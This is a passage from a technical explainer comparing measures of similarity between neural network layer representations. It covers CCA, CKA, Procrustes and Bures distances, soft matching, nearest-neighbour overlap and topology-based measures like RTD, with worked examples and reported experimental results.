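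Neither measure is right about all three pairs for every purpose. X and Y are nearly the same in which photographs they place close together, but a later layer can tell day from night only from X or Z.

Canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, provides a continuum between the two measures. Kornblith and colleagues show that each eigenvalue λ enters its sum as λ/(λ + κ), where κ is a constant the researcher sets. With suitable normalisation, κ = 0 gives mean squared CCA for layers of equal width, and the score approaches linear CKA as κ grows. At κ = 1, X and Y score 0.80 and X and Z score 0.20. Kornblith and colleagues judged this form less useful for exploring networks because researchers have to choose κ, and the choice makes it less clear what "similar" means.

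### The layer-matching test of 2019

CKA became popular largely because of one test. Kornblith and colleagues reasoned that if two networks differ only in their starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure gave the corresponding layer the highest similarity score. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

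| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |

Normalisation alone accounts for the gap between HSIC and CKA. Without it, a layer with large activations can get the highest similarity score in every comparison. Mean CCA did much worse than chance, so it must have consistently given particular wrong layers the highest scores.

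Layers of networks trained on the same labels might score as similar only because they all separate the ten classes. Kornblith and colleagues checked this on a similar network by computing CKA within each class and averaging the results. The averages were close to the scores for all images together, so class separation does not fully explain the similarity.

The result did not hold for Transformers. On encoders with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German, every measure did far better than guessing. Linear CKA matched between 73.6% and 95.6% of sublayers, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers recorded activations. Mean squared CCA matched between 87.8% and 95.3%, and beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. CKA did reveal something that CCA missed, because the attention and feed-forward sublayers that alternate in a Transformer differ in the scale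 of their features.

The test is a reasonable minimum requirement, but to pass it, a measure only has to score the right layer higher than the others. Passing does not show that a score of 0.9 means anything in particular, and the large margin comes from one small design on one dataset.

To see where the layers of two networks agree, Kornblith and colleagues multiplied the eigenvectors of one network's Gram matrix by the Gram matrix of the other. The two matrices had similar effects on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, but these eigenvectors spanned far fewer dimensions than the layer has. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA score between such layers can therefore reflect similarity in only a small share of their dimensions.

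### The RBF kernel

CKA can use other kernels than the inner product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that resizing the whole layer has no effect.

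With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between two inputs drops to 0.04 at a distance of 2.5σ. If σ is 0.2 of the median distance, two inputs at half the median distance count as almost unrelated, and only close pairs influence the score. If σ is 0.8 of the median, the similarity drops to 0.04 at twice the median distance. In terms of RSA, Williams shows that the kernel replaces each distance by 2 − 2k, where k is the kernel similarity. This value rises with distance and then levels off, so large distances become nearly equal while small ones stay distinct. When σ is very large, the kernel is approximately linear in the squared distance, so the score approaches linear CKA.

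In the test on convolutional networks, the RBF kernel matched 80.6% of layers at a fraction of 0.2, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. Kornblith and colleagues used the linear kernel by default because the RBF kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments. On Transformers, however, the RBF kernel matched up to 98.1% of layers at a fraction of 0.4, against 95.6% for the best linear result. A nonlinear kernel can therefore help, but it adds a setting to choose.

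### Computing CKA in batches

A Gram matrix for n examples has n² entries. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each layer's matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes in 32-bit floating point.

The linear kernel avoids this problem for narrow layers. By the identity above, we can compute the score from YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY alone, and their sizes depend on the number of neurons. Each is a sum over inputs, so we can process the images in small groups, called minibatches, and add up the results. Correcting for the column averages then gives exactly the score for the full dataset.

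With an RBF kernel, or with layers too wide for those matrices, we can only approximate CKA. We can, for example, compute the three HSIC values in each minibatch, average each of them over all minibatches, and then take the ratio. With a batch of 256 inputs, each Gram matrix has only 65,536 entries. But averaging cancels only random errors, and the HSIC formula above also has a systematic error that grows as the batch shrinks. The method therefore needs the unbiased HSIC estimator that Song and colleagues published in 2007. The ratio can still be slightly off, even though the three estimates in it are unbiased.

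### What the variance weighting hides

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) measured this weighting by altering one principal component of a neural recording at a time and comparing the altered data with the original. The paper proved that the effect on CKA depends on the square of the component's variance, and confirmed this on five datasets. For normalised Bures similarity, a relative of Procrustes distance that also works from Gram matrices, the effect is only proportional to the variance. That measure gives 0.99 for X and Y and 0.01 for X and Z, so it also favours large components, but much less steeply than CKA.

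As a result, a layer can lose many small components with little effect on its CKA score. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) removed principal components from layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 until the altered layer scored as less similar to the original than two separately trained networks are to each other. On average, CKA reached that threshold only after about 99% of the components were removed, compared with 96% for a measure based on persistent homology and 90% for the paper's own measure. Although the paper was promoting a competing measure, its result is consistent with CKA's formula.

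Whether this loss matters depends on what the small components do. Csiszárik and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a linear layer that could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 directions. The joined network was less accurate when they chose these directions to preserve as much variance as possible than when they trained the linear layer on the task. They concluded that the size of a component does not correspond directly to how much information it carries. Training on the task also helped when they placed no limit on the number of directions, so some of the gap has another cause.

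Large components can also change with little effect on accuracy. In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear layer into a single trained network and trained that layer to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it, while preserving the network's outputs. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. By comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 for separately trained residual networks that they had joined successfully.

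A low score may even reflect only how many neurons a network uses for each feature. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that scaling or duplicating features changes their weights in linear CKA. Suppose one layer has one neuron each for u₁ and u₂, and another has ten copies of the u₁ neuron and one of the u₂ neuron. Both layers contain the same two features, but their CKA is 0.77. Li and colleagues had suspected that real networks differ in this way.

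The weighting often changes the details of a finding more than its overall pattern. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain activity across people viewing scenes, first with RSA and then with CKA. Across brain regions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. But CKA gave higher scores to the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region further along the visual pathway, and lower scores to the early visual areas. The paper attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

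## What do alignment and nearest-neighbour measures see differently?

Alignment measures explicitly pair up the neurons or axes of two layers to compare them. CKA and nearest-neighbour measures need no pairing, but nearest-neighbour measures ignore most of the distances that CKA uses.

### Procrustes distance

For two centred representations X and Y of equal width, the orthogonal Procrustes distance is

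d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. Finding the best Q takes no search. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

and only the last term depends on Q. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the choice Q = VUᵀ turns the trace into the sum of the singular values, and no other rotation gives a larger one. This sum is the nuclear norm, ‖XᵀY‖∗, so

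d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The second formula also works for layers of different widths, where it gives the same result as padding the narrower layer with columns of zeros.

For the two-neuron layers A and B from the CCA example, AᵀB has singular values 24 and 8. The squared lengths of A and B are 16 and 208, so d² = 16 + 208 − 2(24 + 8) = 160, and the distance is about 12.6. Much of this distance reflects B's larger activations. To remove the effect of size, we can use the angle whose cosine is ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖‖Y‖). For A and B, the cosine is 0.55.

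This cosine is the normalised Bures similarity, which researchers usually compute from Gram matrices. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that the two are equal. They also proved that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, a measure from quantum information theory:

d² = tr K + tr L − 2 tr((K^½ L K^½)^½),

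where K and L are the centred Gram matrices. Procrustes distance therefore belongs to two families at once, since rotating the neurons and comparing the tables of inputs give the same number.

The Bures score gives less weight to large components than CKA does because it sums the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA sums their squares. In A and B, this changes how much of the total comes from the animal–vehicle direction.

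| Measure | Share from the animal–vehicle direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 63% | 0.80 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 25% | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 10% | 0.28 |

Harvey and colleagues also derived loose bounds on how far the Bures score and CKA can diverge. For two layers of rank 100 with a CKA of 0.5, the bounds allow any Bures score from 0.07 to 1. On random matrices, the two scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three, so a threshold chosen for one does not carry over to the other.

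### Why the triangle inequality matters

A distance is a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only for representations that count as equivalent, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. One minus CKA can violate the triangle inequality. For layers of one neuron each, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose the second layer's neuron correlates at 0.87 with both the first's and the third's, which correlate with each other at 0.5. One minus CKA is then about 0.25 from the second layer to each of the others, but 0.75 from the first to the third, which is more than the sum of the other two distances.

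If a distance measure violates the triangle inequality, two networks can both be close to a third but far from each other. When researchers compare many networks, a clustering program may group those two together because both are close to the third. Satisfying the inequality prevents this and also helps when averaging networks, for example by finding the representation with the smallest total squared distance to all of them.

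Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, showed how to construct metrics of this kind. The permitted transformations must preserve lengths and form a group, which means that combining or reversing them gives another permitted transformation. The triangle inequality then follows in one line. Let T₁ be the transformation that best fits Y to X, and T₂ the one that best fits Z to Y. Then

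d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZT₂T₁‖ ≤ ‖X − YT₁‖ + ‖YT₁ − ZT₂T₁‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

The first step holds because T₂T₁ is also permitted, and the last because T₁ preserves lengths. A small change is often enough to turn an existing score into a metric. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, and the angle itself is a metric. In the example, the angles are 41, 41 and 76 degrees.

Williams and colleagues found that they could represent large collections of networks as points in ordinary Euclidean space with little distortion of the distances between networks. This let them apply standard statistical tools to the points. They used this approach to predict each mouse visual cortex region's position in the anatomical hierarchy from its responses to images.

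### From Procrustes to CCA

Williams and colleagues connect Procrustes distance to CCA through partial whitening. Before aligning two centred layers, they replace each layer X with

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−½)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this leaves X unchanged, and the angle is the Procrustes one. At α = 0 it gives every direction the same variance, and the cosine of the angle becomes the mean canonical correlation. For A and B, the cosine is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.58 at 0.5, 0.70 at 0.1 and 0.80 at 0. Between the two ends, the result also depends on the overall size of the activations, so a given α does not mean the same thing for every pair of layers.

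More flexible alignment requires more inputs because it can fit chance patterns in the sample. In tests by Williams and colleagues on convolutional networks, distances that ignore linear transformations needed more images to stabilise than stricter distances did.

Flattening a convolutional layer adds to the problem, since a rotation can then mix activations from different positions in the image. If the layer's positions were scrambled in the same way for every image, the scrambled layer would still fit the original perfectly. Williams and colleagues instead treated each position as a separate sample and rotated only the filters. The resulting distance approached its final value with fewer images, while the distance between flattened layers was still rising at 10,000 images.

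### Predicting one layer from another

Linear regression permits any weight matrix W, not just rotations. Its score is the share of variance in Y that a linear prediction from X explains:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖².

Swapping the layers changes the score. Predicting A from B gives 0.68, but predicting B from A gives 0.38. Each layer predicts the other's animal–vehicle direction perfectly, but only 36% of the variance in the other's second direction. B's score is lower because the second direction accounts for 96% of the variance in B and only half in A. The score also changes with the direction of prediction when one layer contains a component the other lacks. A layer that contains both u₁ and u₂ perfectly predicts a layer that contains only u₁, while the reverse prediction explains only half the variance if the two components are equally large.

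Layers with different geometries can also get a perfect score. For example, the layers [10u₁, u₂] and [u₁, u₂] from the CKA examples predict each other perfectly, but their CKA is 0.71.

Neuroscientists often use regression to compare networks with brain recordings. As Williams points out in The Transmitter, a network's activity may predict the recordings well even when the recordings don't predict the network's activity. We therefore can't tell from a high score how much else the network represents, and the score may also reflect overfitting. The regression weights W can undo any invertible linear transformation of the predicting layer's activity X, so by Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, a wide enough layer fits any target, even if its activity is random numbers. Researchers guard against overfitting by fitting W on some inputs and scoring it on others.

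### Matching single neurons

The strictest alignment allows only reordering the neurons. One-to-one matching distance is the minimum of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutations P of the neurons. Finding the best permutation is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the layer's width.

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Li and colleagues' best-partner matching lets several neurons share a partner, so the layers can differ in width, but it makes wide layers look similar to almost any other layer. For example, if three layers contain [u₁], [u₂] and [u₁, u₂], the neuron in each of the first two has a perfect match in the third, even though the first two layers have nothing in common with each other.

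Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, treat matching as a transport problem. Each of the D neurons in the first layer supplies 1/D units of material, and each of the D′ neurons in the second needs 1/D′ units. Shipping a unit from neuron i to neuron j costs the squared distance between their columns of activations. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount shipped, then

d(X, Y)² = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

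When two layers have the same width, no neuron needs to split its supply, so the best plan is a permutation and the distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √D. A related score replaces the costs with correlations and averages them using the plan's weights. It gives [u₁] and [u₁, u₂] a similarity of 0.5, because half of the first layer's supply must go to u₂, which doesn't match u₁.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) treats the soft matching score as a form of prediction, in which the transport plan sets how much each source neuron contributes to predicting each target neuron. Regression constrains these weights far less. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies the same idea to whole layers, so it can also match networks of different depths.

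Soft matching is still sensitive to how many neurons represent each feature. The earlier two layers, which differ only in whether they have one or ten copies of the u₁ neuron, have a soft-matching score of 0.59, even lower than their CKA of 0.77.

### When does neuron identity matter?

Neuron identity matters when an explanation refers to particular neurons. A researcher might find that one neuron detects edges and predict what deleting it will do. The finding applies to a second network only if that network has a matching neuron, and measures that ignore rotation cannot test whether it does. Khosla and Williams give the example of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Many of these filters detect edges, but after a random rotation hardly any do. Procrustes distance, CKA and CCA treat the two versions as equivalent if we record activations before the nonlinearity.

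To test whether separately trained networks share axes, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations and recomputed the soft matching score. If only the subspaces matched, rotation should make no systematic difference, but the score fell steadily in both early and late layers. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training data (CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100). The axes therefore match better than chance. Many individual neurons can still lack a good partner, as Li and colleagues found, because a modest average correlation is enough to make the score fall under rotation.

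Khosla and Williams also compared four image networks with brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 images. Regression scores differed little between the networks or between the three visual pathways. With soft matching, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers as models of the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and all four networks fitted that pathway better than the other two pathways. This matches what neuroscientists expected, but their expectation does not independently confirm the result. Each voxel in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the result is not direct evidence about single neurons in the brain.

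Neuron identity matters less for claims about directions. For example, a linear readout that tells animals from vehicles can use any weighted sum of neurons, so a low matching score can be misleading for this kind of claim. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) considers superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to store more features than it has neurons. Two networks may then hold the same features in different mixtures of neurons, and soft matching would underestimate what they share.

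### Comparing nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour measures find the k inputs closest to each input in each of two layers, then compare the two sets. If the sets share s members, the overlap is s/k. The Jaccard similarity divides s by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined, which gives s/(2k − s). With five of ten neighbours in common, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.33. The score is the average over all N inputs. Random neighbours would overlap by k/(N − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

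Nearest-neighbour measures can agree perfectly on layers that are arranged very differently overall. Suppose two layers of one neuron each place six photographs on a line:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Lorry | Bus | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |

In both layers the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the lorry's is the bus and the rose's is the tulip, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. But the vehicles and the flowers have swapped places between the layers, and linear CKA is 0.11. At k = 2 the overlap drops to 0.5, because each photograph's second neighbour comes from a different pair in each layer. At k = 5 it returns to 1, because every other photograph is then a neighbour. A neighbour score therefore means little without k and the number of inputs.

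Overlap also ignores the order of the shared neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues describe variants that compare ranks and give the closest neighbours more weight.

CKNNA is a hybrid of CKA and neighbour overlap that researchers have used to argue that separately trained networks converge. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, who credit it to Huh and colleagues, define a mask α(i, j) that equals 1 if inputs i and j are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both layers, and 0 otherwise. With

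⟨K, L⟩_α = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j)KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

for centred Gram matrices K and L, the score is

CKNNA = ⟨K, L⟩_α / √(⟨K, K⟩_α · ⟨L, L⟩_α).

If the mask keeps every entry, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA. For the six photographs at k = 1, CKNNA is only 0.41, even though the two layers have the same nearest-neighbour pairs and the same distances within them. CKNNA is not purely local, because the inner products also depend on how far each pair lies from the mean. In this form of the formula, a pair that is close in only one layer drops out of all three sums, so it does not lower the score directly.

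Shenfeld and colleagues used CKNNA to study how further training changes a language model. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, and others on example answers written in advance. They then compared each copy with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had a similarity of 0.94 to the original, and those trained on examples had 0.56. The copies trained on examples had also lost more of their earlier abilities, which makes it more plausible that their lower score reflects a change that matters.

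### The measures side by side

The table summarizes the measures discussed so far, for N inputs and layers of about D neurons, with N larger than D. Compute estimates leave out constant factors. "Rotation" includes reflection and reordering, and "global" means all inputs count, however far apart they are.

| Measure | What it ignores | Metric? | Local or global | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | All invertible affine transformations | No, but its angle is | Global | ND² + D³ |
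| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | No | Global | ND² + D³ |
| PWCCA | Neuron order, uniform scaling, translation | No | Global | ND² + D³ |
| RSA (distances, correlation) | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | No | Global | N²D |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | No, but its angle is | Global | ND² or N²D |
| RBF CKA (σ set from median distance) | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | No, but its angle is | More local as σ shrinks | N²D |
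| Procrustes (Bures) distance | Rotation, translation | Yes | Global | ND² + D³ |
| Procrustes angle | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | Yes | Global | ND² + D³ |
| Partial whitening (0 < α < 1) | Rotation, translation | Yes | Global | ND² + D³ |
| Linear regression | Affine changes to the predicting layer; rotation, uniform scaling and translation of the other | No | Global | ND² + D³ |
| Best-partner correlation | Neuron order, scale and mean of each neuron | No | Global | ND² |
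| One-to-one matching distance | Neuron order | Yes | Global | ND² + D³ |
| Soft matching distance (centred, normalised) | Neuron order, uniform scaling, translation | Yes | Global | ND² + D³ log D |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Rotation, uniform scaling; also translation if it uses Euclidean distance | No | Local | N²D |
| CKNNA | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | No | Mostly local | N²D |

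## How do persistence-based measures work, and how do they relate to CCA and CKA?

CKA and most nearest-neighbour measures start from the distances between inputs within each layer. Measures built on persistent homology use the same distances but record the distance at which groups of inputs merge and whether the point cloud has holes.

### From a distance threshold to a barcode

For a given threshold α, we can link every pair of inputs whose activation vectors are at most α apart. At α = 0, every input is separate. As α grows, the links join inputs into clusters, until one cluster contains all of them. *Distributions of Matching Distances in Topological Data Analysis* (2018) points out that usually no single threshold reveals all the structure in the data. Persistent homology therefore considers every threshold and records the values of α at which the structure changes.

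Suppose a layer A has one neuron, whose activations on inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 5. At α = 0, each input is its own cluster. Inputs 1 and 2 merge at α = 1, and input 3 joins them at α = 4, its distance from input 2. Each merge ends one cluster, so the barcode contains a bar of length 1 and a bar of length 4. A third bar never ends, because one cluster always remains. Every point cloud has such a bar, so comparisons leave it out.

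With n inputs there are n − 1 mergers. The links that cause them form a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The lengths of those links are the lengths of the bars. In A, these lengths add up to 5.

Measuring loops requires a rule for when a hole closes. The usual rule, the Vietoris–Rips construction, fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its corners are linked. Suppose four inputs sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At α = 1, the four sides appear and enclose a hole. At α = 1.41, the diagonals appear, the triangles fill in and the hole closes. The barcode for loops therefore has one bar, from 1 to 1.41. Cavities work the same way, with a tetrahedron filling in once its four corners are linked. Holes of higher dimension can also be measured, but Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural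 network architectures*, notes that they require a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. Long bars are more likely than short ones to reflect real structure, since short bars often come from noise.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

According to the stability theorem, small changes in the distances cause only small changes in the barcode, as measured by the bottleneck distance. This distance is defined by pairing bars from one barcode with bars from the other, where some bars may be left unpaired. The mismatch of a pair is the difference between the two starting points or between the two end points, whichever is larger. The mismatch of an unpaired bar is half its length. Each pairing has a largest mismatch, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest such value over all possible pairings.

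Let w and w̃ be two tables of distances between the same inputs. By the theorem, if |wᵢⱼ − w̃ᵢⱼ| ≤ δ for every pair of inputs, the bottleneck distance between the barcodes is at most δ, whether the bars represent clusters, loops or cavities. This is because any link present at threshold α in either table is present by α + δ in the other. If noise moves each activation vector by at most ε, each distance changes by at most 2ε, and so do the ends of the bars.

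The guarantee covers noise in the activations but not a change of inputs. Świder warns that a single extra point in the middle of a loop can change the barcode considerably. For example, a fifth input at the centre of the square links to all four corners at α = 0.71. The sides then appear at α = 1 and complete four triangles, which fill in immediately, so the loop never forms.

The guarantee also weakens when we add up the bars. Each of the n − 1 cluster bars can change by up to δ, so their total can change by up to (n − 1)δ. For 500 inputs, that is 499 times the maximum change in any single distance. Several of the measures below use such totals.

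### Comparing barcodes without matching the inputs

Now suppose a second layer, B, places inputs 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 5 and 1. Inputs 1 and 3 merge at α = 1, and input 2 joins them at α = 4. The barcode is the same as A's, so the bottleneck distance is 0. But the input closest to input 1 is input 2 in A and input 3 in B, and linear CKA between the layers is only 0.02. The stability theorem allows this because similar distances must produce similar barcodes, but similar barcodes can come from very different distances.

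Two other measures also can't distinguish A from B, because B is A with inputs 2 and 3 swapped, and relabelling the inputs doesn't change their results. The Geometry Score, which Khrulkov and Oseledets introduced in 2018 to evaluate image generators, computes barcodes for many random subsets of each point cloud. It records the share of thresholds at which there are no loops, one loop, two loops and so on, and compares the two clouds' average shares. The intrinsic multi-scale distance (IMD) uses a graph instead of barcodes. It links each input to its nearest neighbours and computes the eigenvalues λᵢ of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which determine how heat would spread along the links. It then compares the sums Σᵢ exp(−tλᵢ) of the two layers over all times t.

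Persistence-based measures are useful when the two point clouds have no inputs in common, such as real and generated images. For two layers that processed the same inputs, these measures discard information that CCA and CKA use.

Świder used barcodes of this kind to compare image networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. He computed a separate barcode for each class and compared the barcodes by bottleneck distance. Networks with similar architectures tended to have similar topology, and topology changed more smoothly from layer to layer in deeper networks. Removing outliers made little difference, despite the method's theoretical sensitivity to them, but he concluded that researchers should only compare representations with the same number of inputs. Barcodes describe the overall shape of a layer's representation, so two layers could have matching barcodes while grouping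 entirely different photographs together.

### Representation topology divergence

Serguei Barannikov and colleagues introduced representation topology divergence (RTD) in 2022 to make use of the fact that both layers saw the same inputs. It compares one layer with a combination of both, in which two inputs count as close if either layer places them close together. The steps are:

1. Compute the tables of distances w and w̃, and divide each by its 90th percentile so that the layers have a similar scale.
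2. Take the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs, which gives the table min(w, w̃).
3. Build a graph with two copies of every input and one extra point O. Distances among the first copies come from w, and distances among the second copies come from min(w, w̃). The two copies of one input are at distance 0. The first copy of input i is at distance wᵢⱼ from the second copy of input j if i comes before j in the numbering, and infinitely far from it otherwise. O is at distance 0 from every first copy and infinitely far from every second copy.
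4. Compute the barcode of this graph for loops and add up the lengths of the bars.
5. Repeat with the layers swapped, and average the two totals.

We can follow these steps for A and B, leaving out the rescaling because it would affect both layers equally. At α = 1, the second copies of inputs 1 and 3 are linked, because B places these inputs 1 apart. This completes a loop from O through the first copy of input 1, its second copy, the second copy of input 3, and the first copy of input 3, back to O. The loop disappears at α = 4, when inputs 1 and 3 join the same cluster in A. This gives a bar from 1 to 4, whose length, 3, is how much later inputs 1 and 3 merge in A than in the combined table. Swapping the layers also gives 3, so the RTD is 3.

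A loop in the doubled graph can therefore represent a delayed merger of clusters in the original data, or a loop that exists in the combined table but has not yet appeared in the first layer. Klabunde and colleagues describe RTD only in terms of connected components, which omits the second kind of mismatch.

The computation needed for RTD rises steeply with the number of inputs because finding loops requires checking triangles. With 500 inputs, the doubled graph has 1,001 points and up to 167 million possible triangles. The suggested default is therefore to average RTD over ten random subsets of 500 inputs. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between subsets but does not remove the effect of their size. More inputs produce more bars and usually smaller gaps between neighbours, so an RTD from subsets of 500 is not comparable with one from subsets of 5,000.

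### RTD-Lite

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, made the computation much cheaper by dropping loops and keeping only clusters. If T(w) is the total length of the minimum spanning tree for a table w, their score in one direction is

RTD-Lite(w, w̃) = T(w) − T(min(w, w̃)).

The table shows the calculation for A and B, and includes the larger of each pair of distances for later use.

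| Pair of inputs | A | B | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spanning-tree total | 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The total falls from 5 to 2, so the discrepancy is 3. This equals RTD here because three points can't form a loop. A slower version of the algorithm also returns the individual bars, which show where the layers differ. For A and B, it returns one bar of length zero and one from 1 to 4.

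RTD-Lite took 3.75 minutes to compare activations for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while CKA took 36 minutes and full RTD ran out of memory. The comparison is unfavourable to CKA because Tulchinskii and colleagues treat its computation time as growing with the cube of the number of inputs, which linear CKA avoids for narrow layers.

### Symmetric and normalised versions

RTD often depends heavily on which layer comes first. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, compared a single cluster of points with the same points split into two clusters, and the RTD scores in the two directions differed by 13.1. Averaging the two scores hides the difference without explaining it. Max-RTD, an existing variant that uses the larger of each pair of distances, was also asymmetric, but the difference had the opposite sign (−12.4).

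Their solution, SRTD, compares the table of smaller distances directly with the table of larger ones. At any threshold, the smaller distances link inputs that are close in either layer, and the larger distances link only those that are close in both. Neither table depends on the order of the layers. The version restricted to clusters is

SRTD-Lite(w, w̃) = T(max(w, w̃)) − T(min(w, w̃)),

which is 9 − 2 = 7 for A and B. It is always the sum of RTD-Lite and its Max counterpart, here 3 + 4. Wang and Hu also state that SRTD-Lite lies between those two scores, but given this sum, that can generally be true only of half of it. For the full versions with loops, the sum rule is only approximate, but in their cluster tests the gap was at most 3.3%.

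SRTD is still a sum of bar lengths with no upper limit, so a value of 7 is hard to interpret on its own. Wang and Hu's other measure, normalised topological similarity (NTS), ranges from −1 to 1. Like the original form of RSA, it uses rank correlation, but it compares only pairs of inputs linked in the minimum spanning tree of at least one layer. For 1,000 inputs, this reduces the number of pairs from 499,500 to at most 1,998.

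NTS has two versions. NTS-E ranks the remaining pairs by distance, and NTS-M ranks them by merge time, the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to the same cluster. In A and B, all three pairs remain. Their distances are 1, 5 and 4 in A and 5, 1 and 4 in B. These distances rank the pairs in exactly opposite orders, so NTS-E is −1. Their merge times are 1, 4 and 4 in A and 4, 1 and 4 in B, so NTS-M is −0.5.

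NTS-M equals 1 if and only if the merge times have the same order in both layers, including ties, so two layers can score 1 even when their distances differ considerably. In an example by Wang and Hu, two layers with the same merge order score 1 on NTS but only about 0.68 on CKA.

### Connectivity instead of variance

Like linear CKA, RTD and its successors are unaffected by rotation, reflection and translation. Dividing the distances by their 90th percentile removes the effect of uniform scaling. NTS removes it by using ranks, which also makes NTS insensitive to any increasing function applied to all the distances in a layer, such as squaring. Stretching a single axis generally changes all these scores but does not affect CCA, so Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about wide layers does not apply to these scores.

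CKA gives the most weight to components with high variance, whereas RTD-Lite depends on the distances at which clusters merge. Two new layers of one neuron each illustrate this difference. One spaces six inputs evenly at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the other puts the same inputs into two groups, at 0, 1 and 2 and at 8, 9 and 10. The table compares them with A and B and with the layers X, Y and Z from the CKA examples. X and Y share their large component, while X and Z share only their small one. The last column gives the RTD-Lite discrepancy without rescaling, next to the spanning-tree total of a single layer.

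| Pair of layers | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | RTD-Lite discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0 of 12 |
| X and Z | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 9 of 12 |
| A and B | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3 of 5 |
| Even and grouped | 0.96 | 0.91 | 4 of 10 |

CKA and RTD-Lite give similar results on the first three pairs. Both score X and Y as nearly identical, although the small components of X and Y are unrelated. Using persistence therefore does not fix CKA's insensitivity to small components, because these components rarely affect when well-separated clusters merge. The experiment in *Normalized Space Alignment* is consistent with this, since a persistence-based measure detected the removal of principal components only slightly earlier than CKA did.

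The two measures give different results for the last pair. CKA is high because both layers put the inputs in the same order and spread them over the same range. But the evenly spaced layer becomes a single cluster at α = 2, while the grouped layer stays split until α = 6. This difference barely affects CKA, but it matters if a researcher wants to claim that a layer sorts inputs into distinct categories.

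Connectivity can also depend on very few inputs. If we add a seventh input and both layers place it at 5, the gap of 6 in the grouped layer becomes two gaps of 3, and the two groups merge at half the previous threshold. CKA stays the same because 5 is the average position in both layers. One photograph that is ambiguous between two categories could have this effect in a real layer.

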